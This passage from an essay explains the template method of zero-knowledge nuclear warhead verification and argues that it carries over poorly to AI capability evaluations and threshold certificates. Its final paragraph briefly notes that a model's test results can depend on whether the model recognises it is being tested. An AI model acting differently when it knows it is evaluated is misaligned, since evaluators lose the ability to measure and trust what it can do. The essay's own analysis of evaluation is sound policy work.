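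With the *template* method, inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead they accept as genuine. Glaser and his co-authors found a way to do this without an information barrier, which they explain with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, choosing a large random number for each pair and putting that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both. Equal totals indicate that the bags match, and the random number hides how many marbles came from each. If the bags differed, Alice could have prepared one uneven pair to make up the difference, but Bob would leave that pair unchecked only one time in ten.

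For a warhead, neutron counts take the place of marbles. The owner loads the same secret random values into two sets of detectors, one for the reference and one for the object under inspection. In the paper's example, each detector keeps a number from 0 to 7 and starts again at 0 after 7. If a detector starts at 5 and the measurement adds 4, it shows 1. Someone who sees the 1 but doesn't know the starting value learns nothing about the 4. When the inspectors subtract one set of readings from the other, the random values cancel and only differences between the two objects remain. In computer simulations, the removal of 800 grams of plutonium showed up clearly.

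Glaser (2015) describes a version in which the owner loads the detectors with a negative image of the reference, and the inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on which object. The inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat in the first round and about a 95% chance after five. The science magazine Cosmos reports that Philippe and colleagues later compared real objects in this way. Governments have had little use for the method so far, according to the American Physical Society newsletter article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

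For AI evaluations, the attribute method is a good warning about known thresholds, but the template method does not carry over well because it shows that two objects are the same. A developer can already use a hash to show that a model is the one an auditor tested, but the recipient wants to know how dangerous that model is. There is also no reference model that marks the point at which help with a nerve agent becomes unacceptable.

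Warheads are also easier to measure than model capabilities. A model's test results can depend on how much computing the evaluators use and on whether the model recognises the test, whereas the plutonium in a warhead has the same mass however it is inspected. A threshold certificate is also harder to support because it is meant to set an upper limit on what a model can do, while the attribute method only has to show that an object contains *at least* a certain amount of plutonium, which one good measurement can confirm.
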